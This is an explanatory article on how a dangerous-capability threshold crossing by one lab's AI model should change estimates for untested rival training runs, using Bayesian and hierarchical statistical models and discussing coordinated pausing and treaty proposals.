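# What One AI Model Crossing a Dangerous-Capability Threshold Says About Untested Training Runs

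## Why one model's test result is used to judge models nobody has tested

Companies that build the most capable AI models test some of them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a test finds such a capability in one model, rival companies often have, or are building, untested models of about the same strength. The finding is evidence about those models too, because rivals use much the same published research and similar hardware, so their models may well have the same capability. But the first company may have done something that its rivals have not. How much one finding should raise the probability that other models have the capability is a statistical question. Several proposals for controlling AI development depend on the answer, though their authors mostly leave the question open.

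### Training runs, tests and thresholds

A training run is the process that produces one AI model. First, in pretraining, software adjusts the model's internal numbers (billions or more) until the model predicts a huge body of text and other data well. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on selected examples and feedback, turning it into an assistant or an agent that can carry out tasks. The usual measure of a run's size is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives the reasons for measuring runs this way. Capability tends to rise with compute, and inspectors can find and count the physical machines that provide it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the treaty proposals in the review set lower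 thresholds, some as low as 10²¹ FLOP.

A frontier run is an attempt to train a model that matches or beats the best in existence. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give the model tasks that require abilities that could be dangerous if someone misused the model or if it acted on its own, and record how well it does. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an early example. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the evaluation group ARC Evals tested it for dangerous capabilities, using methods that assessed whether a model can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. The group also tested two Claude models from another developer, Anthropic. It concluded that the versions it had tested did not have such capabilities.

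A test result calls for action only if someone has decided beforehand what level of capability is too dangerous. That level is the capability threshold, and a crossing is a finding that a tested model has reached it. (Alaga and Schuett say that a model that shows dangerous capabilities "fails" its evaluation, while other writers say it "passes".) Compute thresholds instead sort training runs by how much compute they use, before anyone knows what the resulting models can do. Scholefield and colleagues treat them as a first filter for picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

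Alaga and Schuett do not specify a capability threshold. They want it to be high, because a pause is an intrusive measure that should be rare, but not so high that a dangerous model falls below it.

### Why comparable runs go untested

Some training runs have not yet produced a finished model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival's model crossed a threshold in February, Anthropic's run would be an obvious candidate for the same capability, but evaluators would have little to test. They can examine a half-trained model, but fine-tuning and better tools may later add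 abilities that it lacks.

Other models are finished, but the public cannot use them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two cases. Anthropic had delayed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which screen for harmful use, were not yet good enough. It had also limited internal use of a frontier model during testing. Staff may therefore be using a model before evaluators have finished testing it. Outsiders have even less information, because they cannot see results that stay private.

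Some developers do not test their models, or do not disclose what they find. Alaga and Schuett expected this in 2023 because tests take time, developers have an incentive to deploy quickly, and by default nobody checks. In June 2026 Amodei was still urging the US government to make testing compulsory for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Six American companies signed an accord at the White House that September, but its commitments are voluntary, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks' *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

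One remedy is to put testers inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can examine training pipelines as well as completed models. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture this access. But a company has to agree to this, and outsiders probably know least about the companies that don't.

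### Who relies on the inference

The plainest case is coordinated pausing. Alaga and Schuett, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model crosses the threshold, its developer stops training and deploying it, and stops work on similar models.
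3. Other developers get word of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

At the third step, a developer stops work on its own model, which may be untested, because of a test result from another developer's model. Alaga and Schuett include similar models because the same capability, or one like it, could otherwise emerge in them. Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities were discovered, but the statement did not specify whose model had to show them.

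All this is a lot to ask on indirect evidence, and which models it applies to depends on what counts as "similar". Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria but decline to choose a measure or a cut-off: "This is an open question that needs more research." Their definition of a frontier model makes the question harder, because a model qualifies partly by differing from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Several of the criteria are also hard to apply. Scholefield and colleagues report the view that architecture is hard to quantify and that no standard measure exists for the amount and quality of training data. Compute is therefore the easiest criterion for an outsider to compare, although EU rules have since supplied some others.

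How much the scheme relies on this inference depends on who runs it. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, from a voluntary pause to a legal duty. In one, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom agree to pause if any one model crosses the threshold. The auditor could then test the other finished models, so the inference would have to hold only until those results came in. In the voluntary version, a developer that runs no tests might still face public pressure to stop solely because of someone else's test result.

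A draft international treaty on AI training gives a similar power to a public body. Its Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires governments to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before they begin. The agency may monitor these smaller runs and ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). If it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers the work safe. Article IV does not define such a class. To pause one, the agency needs some reason to think that the other runs in the class have the same problem, and its only evidence may come from a single monitored run.

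Scholefield and colleagues recommend a different treaty, under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Auditing every such model takes much more work, but it reduces the need to judge one model by another's test results.

Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* is mostly about how much AI already speeds up AI development and where that could lead. Its closing section discusses a possible pause and how developers could check that others had stopped. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), overstated this position. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or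 near the frontier verifiably did so too. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the rest had stopped. That would be hard to confirm because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

A hidden run is the hardest kind of untested run to judge, because nobody outside knows how much compute it used, let alone what the model can do. Any estimate has to come from models that outsiders do know. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If the trigger is one lab's model crossing a dangerous-capability threshold, the adjudicator will have to decide how much that proves about other labs' models.

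The analysts SiliconANGLE interviewed doubted the idea of a global pause. Rob Enderle thought it practically impossible because of the economic and military stakes, and Holger Mueller pointed out that it would help Anthropic keep its lead among business customers. Mueller's concern also applies when a leading company announces that its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. The company may gain if its rivals stop, so they will want to see the test as well as the result.

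In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slower pace, though Johnson reports that he favours pauses in training where safeguards have fallen behind. His plan still calls for judgements about untested models. According to Constantin, one of the rules he wants from Congress would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model. There is no model to test at that point, so the assessor can go only by older models, forecasts and what other companies' models have turned out to do.

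### Bayes' rule with two labs

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability before the evidence, and yields a posterior, the probability after it. What links them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

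posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a new frontier model that nobody has tested, and that there are only two possibilities, both equally likely. If the capability comes from shared progress, such as methods that every lab knows, each lab's model crosses the threshold with probability 0.8. If it does not, each crosses with probability 0.1, by some route of its own. Suppose also that, once it is clear which possibility holds, A's result gives no further information about B's.

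Before any test, the probability that B's model would cross is the average of the two cases:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Now A's model crosses. That was eight times as probable with shared progress (0.8) as without it (0.1), so the likelihood ratio is 8. Even odds become odds of 8 to 1, and the probability of shared progress goes from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%. For lab B this gives:

8/9 × 0.8 + 1/9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72

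B's probability rose from 45% to 72% even though nobody has tested B's model. It rose because the crossing changed the estimate of the conditions in which both labs work.

The ratio of 8 applies to the claim about shared progress. For the claim that lab B's model has the capability, the ratio is only about 3.2, because A's model had a 72% chance of crossing if B's model would cross and a 23% chance if it would not. Applying the 8 directly to B would be a mistake, because it would put B at about 87%, which is higher than the 80% B would have if shared progress were certain.

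Bayes' rule also applies when the result is clean. If A's model had stayed below the threshold, the probability for B would have dropped from 45% to about 23%. Anyone who raises the estimate for B after a crossing but doesn't lower it after a clean result is not applying the rule.

The numbers are invented, and nobody had such precise inputs for the real crossings in biology and cyber. The example also assumes that the test makes no errors and that the labs are equally strong, and it treats a model that barely crosses the threshold the same as one that far exceeds it.

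People easily confuse how probable the capability is after the crossing with how much the crossing changed that probability. Suppose forecasts had already put B at 90% before any testing. That figure could come from a 90% chance of shared progress, with each lab crossing with probability 0.95 if progress is shared and 0.45 if it is not. A's crossing then raises B's probability from 90% to 92.5%, so nearly all of the final probability was already in the forecasts.

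A's crossing can also more than double the probability that B's model has the capability and still leave it below 50%. If the probability of shared progress in the first example started at 5%, A's crossing would raise B's probability from 13.5% to 31%.

A regulator deciding how to treat B's model needs the posterior probability that it has the capability. If that is 92.5%, the grounds for treating the model as dangerous were almost as good the day before A's test, and the regulator gained very little by waiting for it. The size of the change in probability matters when deciding whether one lab's crossing should be the trigger for all the others. That trigger is most useful when the capability was in real doubt and the labs tend to succeed or fail together. If A's success is independent of B's, the likelihood ratio is 1 and B's probability does not change.

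## How much one crossing should change the estimate for another run

Real forecasts and test results come in degrees, which the example with labs A and B left out. A forecaster expects a model to land some distance from the threshold, give or take a few months of progress, and the model's test score may then be barely above the threshold or far above it. A hierarchical normal model can use all of this information. It is called hierarchical because it splits the uncertainty into layers, some of which affect every lab and some only one, and normal because each layer follows a bell curve.

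### Three reasons why a forecast can be wrong

For convenience, the model measures capability in months of progress. An AI system is three months below the threshold if the frontier, at its current pace, would take three months to get from that system's level to the threshold. Dividing a gap in benchmark scores by the frontier's rate of improvement converts it into months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best systems have gained about 14 points a year on it since September 2024, so a system that scores 7 points above its forecast is about six months ahead.

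The capability of any one run is then a sum of four terms:

capability = forecast + shared component + developer effect + run effect

The shared component shifts every lab's results relative to forecast by the same amount, for instance when public methods have advanced further than the forecaster expected. The developer effect covers whatever one company does better or worse than expected in all its runs, for instance because of private data or unusually good engineers. The run effect belongs to a single run and includes design choices and luck. Each of these three terms averages zero, because the forecast already includes anything predictable, and the terms are assumed to be independent.

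Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided up real benchmark results in much the same way. They fitted a regression to 809 language models, with terms for compute, release period and developer, and a remainder for the individual model. The remainder matters because, even among models from the same developer, some were over 40 times as compute-efficient as others.

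Each term has a variance, which measures how uncertain it is (the square of its standard deviation). Variances of independent terms add up:

σ² = shared variance + developer variance + run variance

Here σ is the standard deviation of the whole forecast error. About two times in three, a model lands within σ of its forecast. For two runs at different labs, the only thing their errors have in common is the shared component, so the correlation between them is

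ρ = shared variance / σ²

Two runs at the same lab also have the developer effect in common:

ρ = (shared variance + developer variance) / σ²

ρ measures how strongly two models' departures from forecast are correlated, which is easy to confuse with how alike the models are. Two labs could use identical public methods and still have a ρ near zero if forecasters knew exactly how well those methods worked, because the remaining forecast errors would come from factors specific to each lab.

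### From lab A's score to lab B's forecast

Let the forecasts for the two runs be m₁ at lab A and m₂ at lab B, with the same σ for both. Lab A's model scores y, and we assume for now that the test is perfect. The surprise is y − m₁, the amount by which the model beat its forecast.

The surprise is the total of the shared component, A's developer effect and A's run effect, and the test reveals only the total. The best guess divides it in proportion to the variances, because a more uncertain term is more likely to have caused a large miss. The shared component therefore gets the fraction ρ of the surprise. Lab B has the same shared component, so B's forecast moves up by that much:

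new mean for run 2 = m₂ + ρ(y − m₁)

B's result also becomes a little less uncertain. The shared component accounts for ρσ² of B's variance, and A's test removes the fraction ρ of that. This takes away ρ²σ² and leaves

new variance for run 2 = σ²(1 − ρ²)

A's score leaves the estimate for B unchanged if ρ is 0 and determines B's capability completely if ρ is 1. This is a standard property of two correlated normal variables, and *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) gives it in standardised form. The posterior probability that B's model has the capability is the area under the new bell curve above the threshold.

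Tests are not perfect, so the score also contains a measurement error, with variance τ². Some of the surprise may then come from the test itself, and less of it goes to the shared component. The factor that multiplies the surprise, the slope, falls from ρ to

slope = shared variance / (σ² + τ²)

B's variance also shrinks less than before, to σ² − (shared variance)² / (σ² + τ²).

### A worked example in months

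Suppose forecasts put both runs 3 months below the threshold, with σ = 4 months. The threshold is then 0.75 standard deviations above each forecast, so each model has a 23% chance of having the capability. That is the prior for lab B's model, whatever the value of ρ.

Lab A's model now scores 1 month above the threshold. The forecast was 3 months below, so the surprise is 4 months. With ρ = 0.5, half of the surprise is attributed to the shared component, so B's expected capability rises by 2 months, to 1 month below the threshold. Its standard deviation falls from 4 months to about 3.5, and the probability that B's model has the capability rises to 39%. If A's model had scored 5 months above the threshold, the surprise would have been 8 months, B's expected capability would have risen to 1 month above the threshold, and the probability would have been 61%.

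The table gives the same calculation for other inputs. Its last column is for readers who know that A's model crossed but not by how much.

| Other run | A's margin: 1 month | A's margin: 5 months | Margin unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different lab, ρ = 0.2 | 29% | 36% | 31% |
| Different lab, ρ = 0.5 | 39% | 61% | 46% |
| Different lab, ρ = 0.8 | 53% | 92% | 66% |
| Same lab, ρ = 0.75 | 50% | 87% | 62% |
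| Different lab, ρ = 0.5, with measurement error τ = 3 | 32% | 45% | 39% |

These inputs are invented, but surprises of this size do happen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

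The correlation makes more difference than any other input in the example. If it is weak, even a wide margin at lab A raises the probability of the capability at lab B only from 23% to 36%, while a strong correlation makes it close to certain given the same score. A regulator can't learn the correlation from A's test report alone.

Measurement error lowers the estimate for B more than one might expect. At τ = 3, the 5-month margin gives 45% instead of 61%. The error also makes it less certain that A's own model has the capability. If that model was forecast to score 3 months below the threshold but scores 1 month above it, the probability that it has the capability is 43%. Some of the gap between forecast and score is probably test error, and even a small error could mean the model is actually below the threshold. If the model scores 5 months above the threshold, the probability is 81%. An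 error of 3 months is plausible, since it would produce an interval about as wide as Epoch AI's for Mythos Preview.

### Other runs at the same lab

The row for a second run at lab A is based on a shared variance of 8, a developer variance of 4 and a run variance of 4. An 8-month surprise therefore splits into 4 months for the shared component, 2 for the developer effect and 2 for the run effect. The estimate for a rival's run moves up by only the shared 4 months, while the estimate for A's other run moves up by 6 because it also includes the developer effect, so the same score gives 61% for the rival's run and 87% for A's.

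The size of this difference depends on whether a lab's successes come from the lab or from the particular run. The evidence is mixed. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models from four providers on 84 game-development tasks. Their statistical model splits ability into a provider part and a model-specific part, and about 79% of the spread in ability was between providers. The figure was 76% when they refitted the statistical model without provider structure, and it fell to 25% when they shuffled the provider labels at random.

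Mertens and colleagues found that developer effects explained 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample, while 32% to 47% was specific to individual models. A company's other models are therefore probably only a limited guide to an untested one.

Turkel and colleagues compare levels of ability, so if one provider trains with more compute, that counts as a difference between providers. Mertens and colleagues first remove the effects of compute and release date, as a competent forecast would, so their division between provider and run effects is closer to the one the update should use. It suggests that run effects are substantial and that the extra update for a sister model is moderate. But neither study measures errors in forecasts made beforehand, and Turkel and colleagues cover only one kind of task.

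### The same score can raise or lower the estimate

The margin enters the formulas only through the surprise. This has an odd consequence: a crossing can be good news about other labs.

Lab B's forecast is still 3 months below the threshold, with σ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, and lab A's model scores 1 month above the threshold. If forecasters had expected A's model to be 3 months below, B's probability of crossing rises from 23% to 39%, as before. If they had expected it to be 1 month above, because A has a much larger computing budget, B's expected capability doesn't change. But B's result becomes less uncertain, so B is less likely to far exceed its forecast, and its probability of crossing falls slightly, to 19%. If they had expected A's model to be 5 months above, the shared component would look weaker than they thought, and B's probability would fall to 7%.

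In this set-up, A has to beat its forecast by about 0.8 months before the probability for B goes up at all. Using a crossing as evidence about rivals therefore requires a forecast for the tested model, preferably one written down before the test, to tell whether the model crossed early or on schedule. If A is the first of many to cross, it was probably luckier than most, and its lead over the forecast overstates the shared component.

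### Why forecasters draw different conclusions

In the example, the variance of 16 consists of 8 for the shared component and 8 for everything specific to a lab or run. If a less certain forecaster adds another 16, the effect of A's score on the estimate for B depends on how the added variance is split between these two parts.

- If labs differ more from one another than the example assumed, the extra 16 belongs to the developer and run effects. Then ρ falls to 0.25, and a 5-month margin at A takes B from 30% to 43%.
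- If the forecaster is unsure how far public methods have come, the extra 16 belongs to the shared component. Then ρ rises to 0.75, and the same margin takes B from 30% to 79%.

Both forecasters gave B a 30% chance before the test and saw the same score. Differences between labs lower ρ, because A may have succeeded for reasons specific to its lab. Uncertainty about shared progress raises ρ, because A's result is then evidence about progress that also affects B.

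A forecaster who is very sure of the trend learns the least from A's crossing. With a shared variance of only 1, and the other 8 unchanged, B starts at 16% and reaches just 24% after the 5-month margin. This forecaster attributes nearly all of A's success to factors specific to A. That is reasonable if the confidence in the trend is justified, but the formulas take the variances as given. Someone whose forecasts keep missing in the same direction at several labs should conclude that the shared variance was too small. A full Bayesian version of the model makes this correction by putting priors on the variances.

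### When the developer says only that its model crossed

If a company announces a crossing without publishing the score, the calculation has to average over all the scores above the threshold that A's model could have had.

There is a neat formula for the case in which both forecasts sit exactly at the threshold, so that each model has an even chance. Meyer gives the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below their averages as 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, a result that goes back to Stieltjes in 1889. By symmetry, the probability that both land above is the same. Dividing by the 1/2 chance that A's model crosses gives

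probability for run 2 = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The probability for B is then 56% at ρ = 0.2, 67% at ρ = 0.5 and 80% at ρ = 0.8. If ρ is positive, a report of a crossing without a score always raises the probability for B, but a published score can lower it, as in the case of the disappointing model.

When the forecasts lie below the threshold, there is no such simple formula, so the last column of the table comes from numerical integration, which gives 46% for ρ = 0.5. The average margin of a crossing in that example is 2.3 months, so readers who know only that the model crossed will update too much if the true margin was 1 month and too little if it was 5.

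The probability for B also depends on how far the threshold was above the forecasts. If both forecasts are 8 months below it, or two standard deviations, the prior for each lab is 2.3%. With ρ = 0.5 and no score published, a crossing at A multiplies B's probability by almost eight, but only to 18%. To cross, A probably needed both good luck in its own run and unexpected progress everywhere, and only the progress would carry over to B. Meyer describes the limiting case, in which normal variables have no "tail dependence". As the threshold moves further above the forecasts, the probability that B crosses it, given that A has, goes to zero for any ρ below 1.

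### Adding results from more labs

One score cannot separate shared progress from A's own advantages, but scores from several labs can. If n labs have each tested one run, the estimate of the shared component is the average surprise multiplied by

n × shared variance / (n × shared variance + developer variance + run variance)

With equal shares, as in the main example, this factor is 1/2 for one lab, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

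Suppose lab A beat its forecast by 8 months, which put the probability for every other lab with the same forecast at 61%. Lab B then tests its model. If B also beats its forecast by 8 months, the probability for a third, untested lab C rises to 76%. If B's model lands exactly on its forecast, the probability for C falls to 46%. A second test is very informative here, and somebody can often run one within weeks if B's model is finished.

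A regulator may care more about whether anyone besides A has the capability than about lab C in particular. Before any lab had tested its model, the chance that at least one of two rivals had the capability was 35%. Once A alone has tested and shown a 5-month margin, that chance is 80%, and the chance for each rival individually is 61%. The 80% would be 85% if the rivals' remaining uncertainties were independent, but A's test leaves some uncertainty about the progress common to both, so they tend to cross or fall short together.

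### A very large margin may point to one lab

In the normal model, the estimate of B's score rises by a fixed fraction of the amount by which A's score exceeds its forecast, however large that amount is. With ρ = 0.5, if A crosses the threshold by 13 months, B has a 93% chance of crossing. But A's score would then be 16 months, or four standard deviations, above its forecast, which under the model should happen in about one in 30,000 runs. Most people would suspect that a discovery explained such a high score. The normal model can't account for that possibility because it assigns almost no probability to discoveries of that size.

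Heavy-tailed distributions give extreme values a much higher probability than a normal distribution does, so a very large margin can be evidence of a breakthrough specific to one lab. A simple way to build such a distribution is to mix two normal distributions. Suppose that in 19 cases out of 20, lab A's own effects have a variance of 8, as before, but in one case out of 20 the lab has made a breakthrough and the variance is 136 (a standard deviation of nearly 12 months). Lab B has had no breakthrough. The probability that lab A has made a breakthrough is then 9% after a margin of 5 months at A, 49% after 9 months, and 96% after 13 months.

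The estimate for B then stops rising and starts to fall. The table compares this case with the normal model and with a third case, in which the one-in-twenty jump is in the shared component and so affects every lab.

| A's margin | B, normal model | B, if A may have had a breakthrough | B, if the whole field may have jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 38% | 39% |
| 5 months | 61% | 58% | 64% |
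| 9 months | 81% | 55% | 89% |
| 13 months | 93% | 32% | over 99% |

For small margins the choice hardly matters. At 13 months, the same score means either that B probably lacks the capability or that it almost certainly has it, depending on the choice. An investigator can't tell which from the score alone and would have to find out how A reached it. A secret training method would be a reason to think that rivals are behind, while a published one would be a reason to think that they are not.

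Statisticians have studied this kind of behaviour for decades under the name "conflict resolution". *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* traces it to Bruno de Finetti, who described in 1961 how an observation could have less influence the further it lay from the others.

 

According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Dawid gave formal conditions in 1973 under which an extreme observation leaves the prior estimate unchanged, and O'Hagan generalised them in 1979. Angers and Berger proved in 1991 that some hierarchical models whose middle layer follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, also reject outliers. If lab effects followed such a distribution, a sufficiently extreme score at A would have no effect on the estimate for B. Under the mixture in the table, it would always have some effect.

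The normal model can also underrate an exceptional case, as a baseball example shows. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) uses a well-known data set of 18 batters from the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, against a group average of .265. The normal model pulls every player towards the average by the same proportion, so it predicted that Clemente would hit .290 for the rest of the season. He hit .346. Heavy-tailed priors give similar estimates for ordinary players but pull an exceptional one less towards the average. For AI labs, the normal model can underestimate the exceptional lab and, because of that lab's success, overestimate its rivals.

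The theory does not settle which layer should have the heavy tail. O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the proofs do not cover models as complex as those in everyday use.

Studies of technical progress suggest that jumps are common. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined records in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks, and found that new records came in bursts separated by long gaps. They measured the time between records but not the size of the jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to measuring size. It found that 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance, across 29 technological capabilities, lasted a single year. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the algorithmic innovations it tested brought small gains,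 which together made up roughly 10% of the total improvement. A lab would probably need more than one ordinary innovation to get a year ahead. None of these studies separates jumps at one lab from jumps across the field.

A jump can also start out specific to one lab and later spread to others. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast, gave the best fit on three measures of capability, although a fourth showed no acceleration. By the end of March 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had overtaken OpenAI's o1 on the ECI. A forecaster in the autumn of 2024 would have been right to treat much of OpenAI's lead as specific to OpenAI, but six months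 later should have expected the same advance from other leading labs.

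## How the first crossing was found, and which runs are comparable

The examples so far have assumed that someone picked lab A, tested its model and would have reported the result either way. Often, though, several labs test their models, most of the results stay private, and outsiders hear only about the crossing. In that case, an announcement that lab A's model crossed is still true, but it is weaker evidence about other labs.

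### What an announcement is worth

In the two-lab example, each model crosses the threshold with probability 0.8 under shared progress and 0.1 without it. A crossing at a lab chosen in advance therefore favors shared progress by a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability of a crossing in an untested run at the other lab from 45% to 72%.

Now suppose that five labs have tested their models, and outsiders know only that at least one crossed. With shared progress this was almost bound to happen, since the chance that all five fall short is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. Without shared progress it was still fairly likely, because five labs had five chances to get there by a route of their own:

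1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.41, or 2.4, and the probability that a sixth, untested lab's run crosses the threshold rises from 45% to only 60%. If twenty labs had tested, the ratio would be 1.1 and the probability for the untested run would be 47%. Learning which lab's model crossed doesn't change these probabilities if each lab was equally likely to be the one in the news.

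Results from models that did not cross count as well. A model falls short with probability 0.2 under shared progress and 0.9 without it, so each clean result multiplies the odds of shared progress by 2/9. If lab A crossed but two other labs tested their models and fell short, the ratio is

8 × 2/9 × 2/9 ≈ 0.40

and the untested run drops to 30%, below where it began. One success in three looks more like a lab's own discovery than like progress that reached everyone.

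| What outsiders know | Likelihood ratio for shared progress | Probability for an untested run |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A, chosen in advance, crossed | 8 | 72% |
| At least one of five labs crossed | 2.4 | 60% |
| Lab A crossed, one other lab fell short | 1.8 | 55% |
| Lab A announced a crossing, four other labs tested but kept silent, and labs announce half of all crossings | 1.3 | 49% |
| Lab A crossed, two other labs fell short | 0.40 | 30% |
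| Lab A crossed, four other labs fell short | 0.02 | 11% |

The drop below 45% depends on the invented inputs. If shared progress gave each lab only an even chance of crossing, an untested run would start with a 30% chance, and one crossing in three tests would raise that slightly, to 34%. But with either set of inputs, a forecaster who leaves out the clean results overestimates the chance that an untested run crosses.

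The same headline about the same five labs can lead to either the 60% or the 11% in the table, depending on what outsiders can infer from the other four labs' silence. Silence means that those labs' models fell short if labs always publish their results, but it is much weaker evidence if they publish only when it suits them. A company whose model has crossed the threshold may keep quiet to avoid scrutiny or announce the result to show how strong its model is. A regulator should therefore find out how many labs ran the test before drawing conclusions from a crossing.

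EU officials can find this out more easily than most. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, a report on each model around the time it goes on the market. The report must contain all the evaluation results that bear on the model's risks, so the AI Office also learns about models that fell short of a threshold. But the report may come too late to help with a model that is still in training or in internal use.

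### The first lab to cross was probably lucky

When several labs compete to score highest on a noisy test, the winner is usually a strong lab that also had good luck. Its score therefore tends to overstate its model's capability. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

The model in months shows how large the effect can be. Take five labs whose forecasts are all 3 months below the threshold, with the same inputs as before: a standard deviation of 4 months, half of the variance shared, and a measurement error of 3 months. Even if public methods advance exactly as forecast, the best of the five scores will on average be 4.8 months above forecast, which is 1.8 months over the threshold. On average, that lead consists of

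- 2.5 months of test error,
- 1.1 months of luck in the particular run, and
- 1.1 months of real advantage at the developer.

The winning model's true capability is then still 0.7 months below the threshold on average. Only the 1.1 months that come from the developer are expected to carry over to the same lab's next run.

The estimates for every lab depend on whether lab A was the only lab tested or the best of several. With these inputs, if A was the only one, a score 1 month above the threshold raises a rival's probability of having the capability from 23% to 32%. If the same score is the best of five, and outsiders don't know the other four, a sixth lab's probability falls to 17%. Lab A beat its forecast by 4 months, but the best of five labs would be expected to beat it by slightly more, so the result slightly lowers the estimate of shared progress. The probability that A's own model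 has the capability is also lower, at 29% instead of 43%. If the score is 5 months above the threshold, the sixth lab's probability still rises, but to 36% instead of the 45% it would reach if A were the only lab tested.

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey gave general methods for estimating the true value of an option that someone picked because it scored best. One approach is to work out which scores to expect given that this option won. That removes the bias, but it can give extremely wide intervals when the top scores were close, a difficulty that *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls the "exploding interval problem". Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method limits the width of the intervals, but *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that it still makes some correction when the winner is so far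 ahead that none is needed.

The correction should be small if lab A is a year ahead of rivals whose scores are known, and large if several labs are within a few months of one another. The second situation is probably the usual one, since Amodei says the American frontier companies are close to one another.

A Bayesian with the right forecasts and all five scores needs no separate correction, because the formulas already pull every score towards its forecast. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) cites similar Bayesian corrections in other fields, for tests of new product features and for genetic association studies. In AI, the other four scores and the forecasts are often missing. The EU's Code may help with the forecasts. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give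 the estimate as a probability distribution.

### Which runs the update applies to

The 72% for lab B also depended on assuming that B's model was as likely to cross as A's. Statisticians call a set of runs exchangeable if swapping their names changes no probability, so that "A crosses and B does not" is exactly as likely as "B crosses and A does not". In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable yes-or-no events in an indefinitely long sequence behave as if they all had the same unknown success rate. Each result is then evidence about that rate, and so about every later event. In the two-lab example the unknown rate is either 0.8 or 0.1.

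Training runs are exchangeable for a forecaster who has no information for ranking them, even if the runs differ. The same two runs can therefore be exchangeable for an outsider but not for an engineer at lab B who knows that B's run has gone badly.

If the forecaster can rank the runs, A's result still matters, but its effect on the forecast for B depends on B's rank. Suppose lab B used a tenth of A's compute, so its model crosses with probability 0.4 under shared progress and 0.02 without it. B's overall probability of crossing starts at 21%. A's crossing raises the probability of shared progress to 89%, as before, but this raises B's probability only to 36%. Using 72%, the figure for an equally strong lab, would double the correct estimate.

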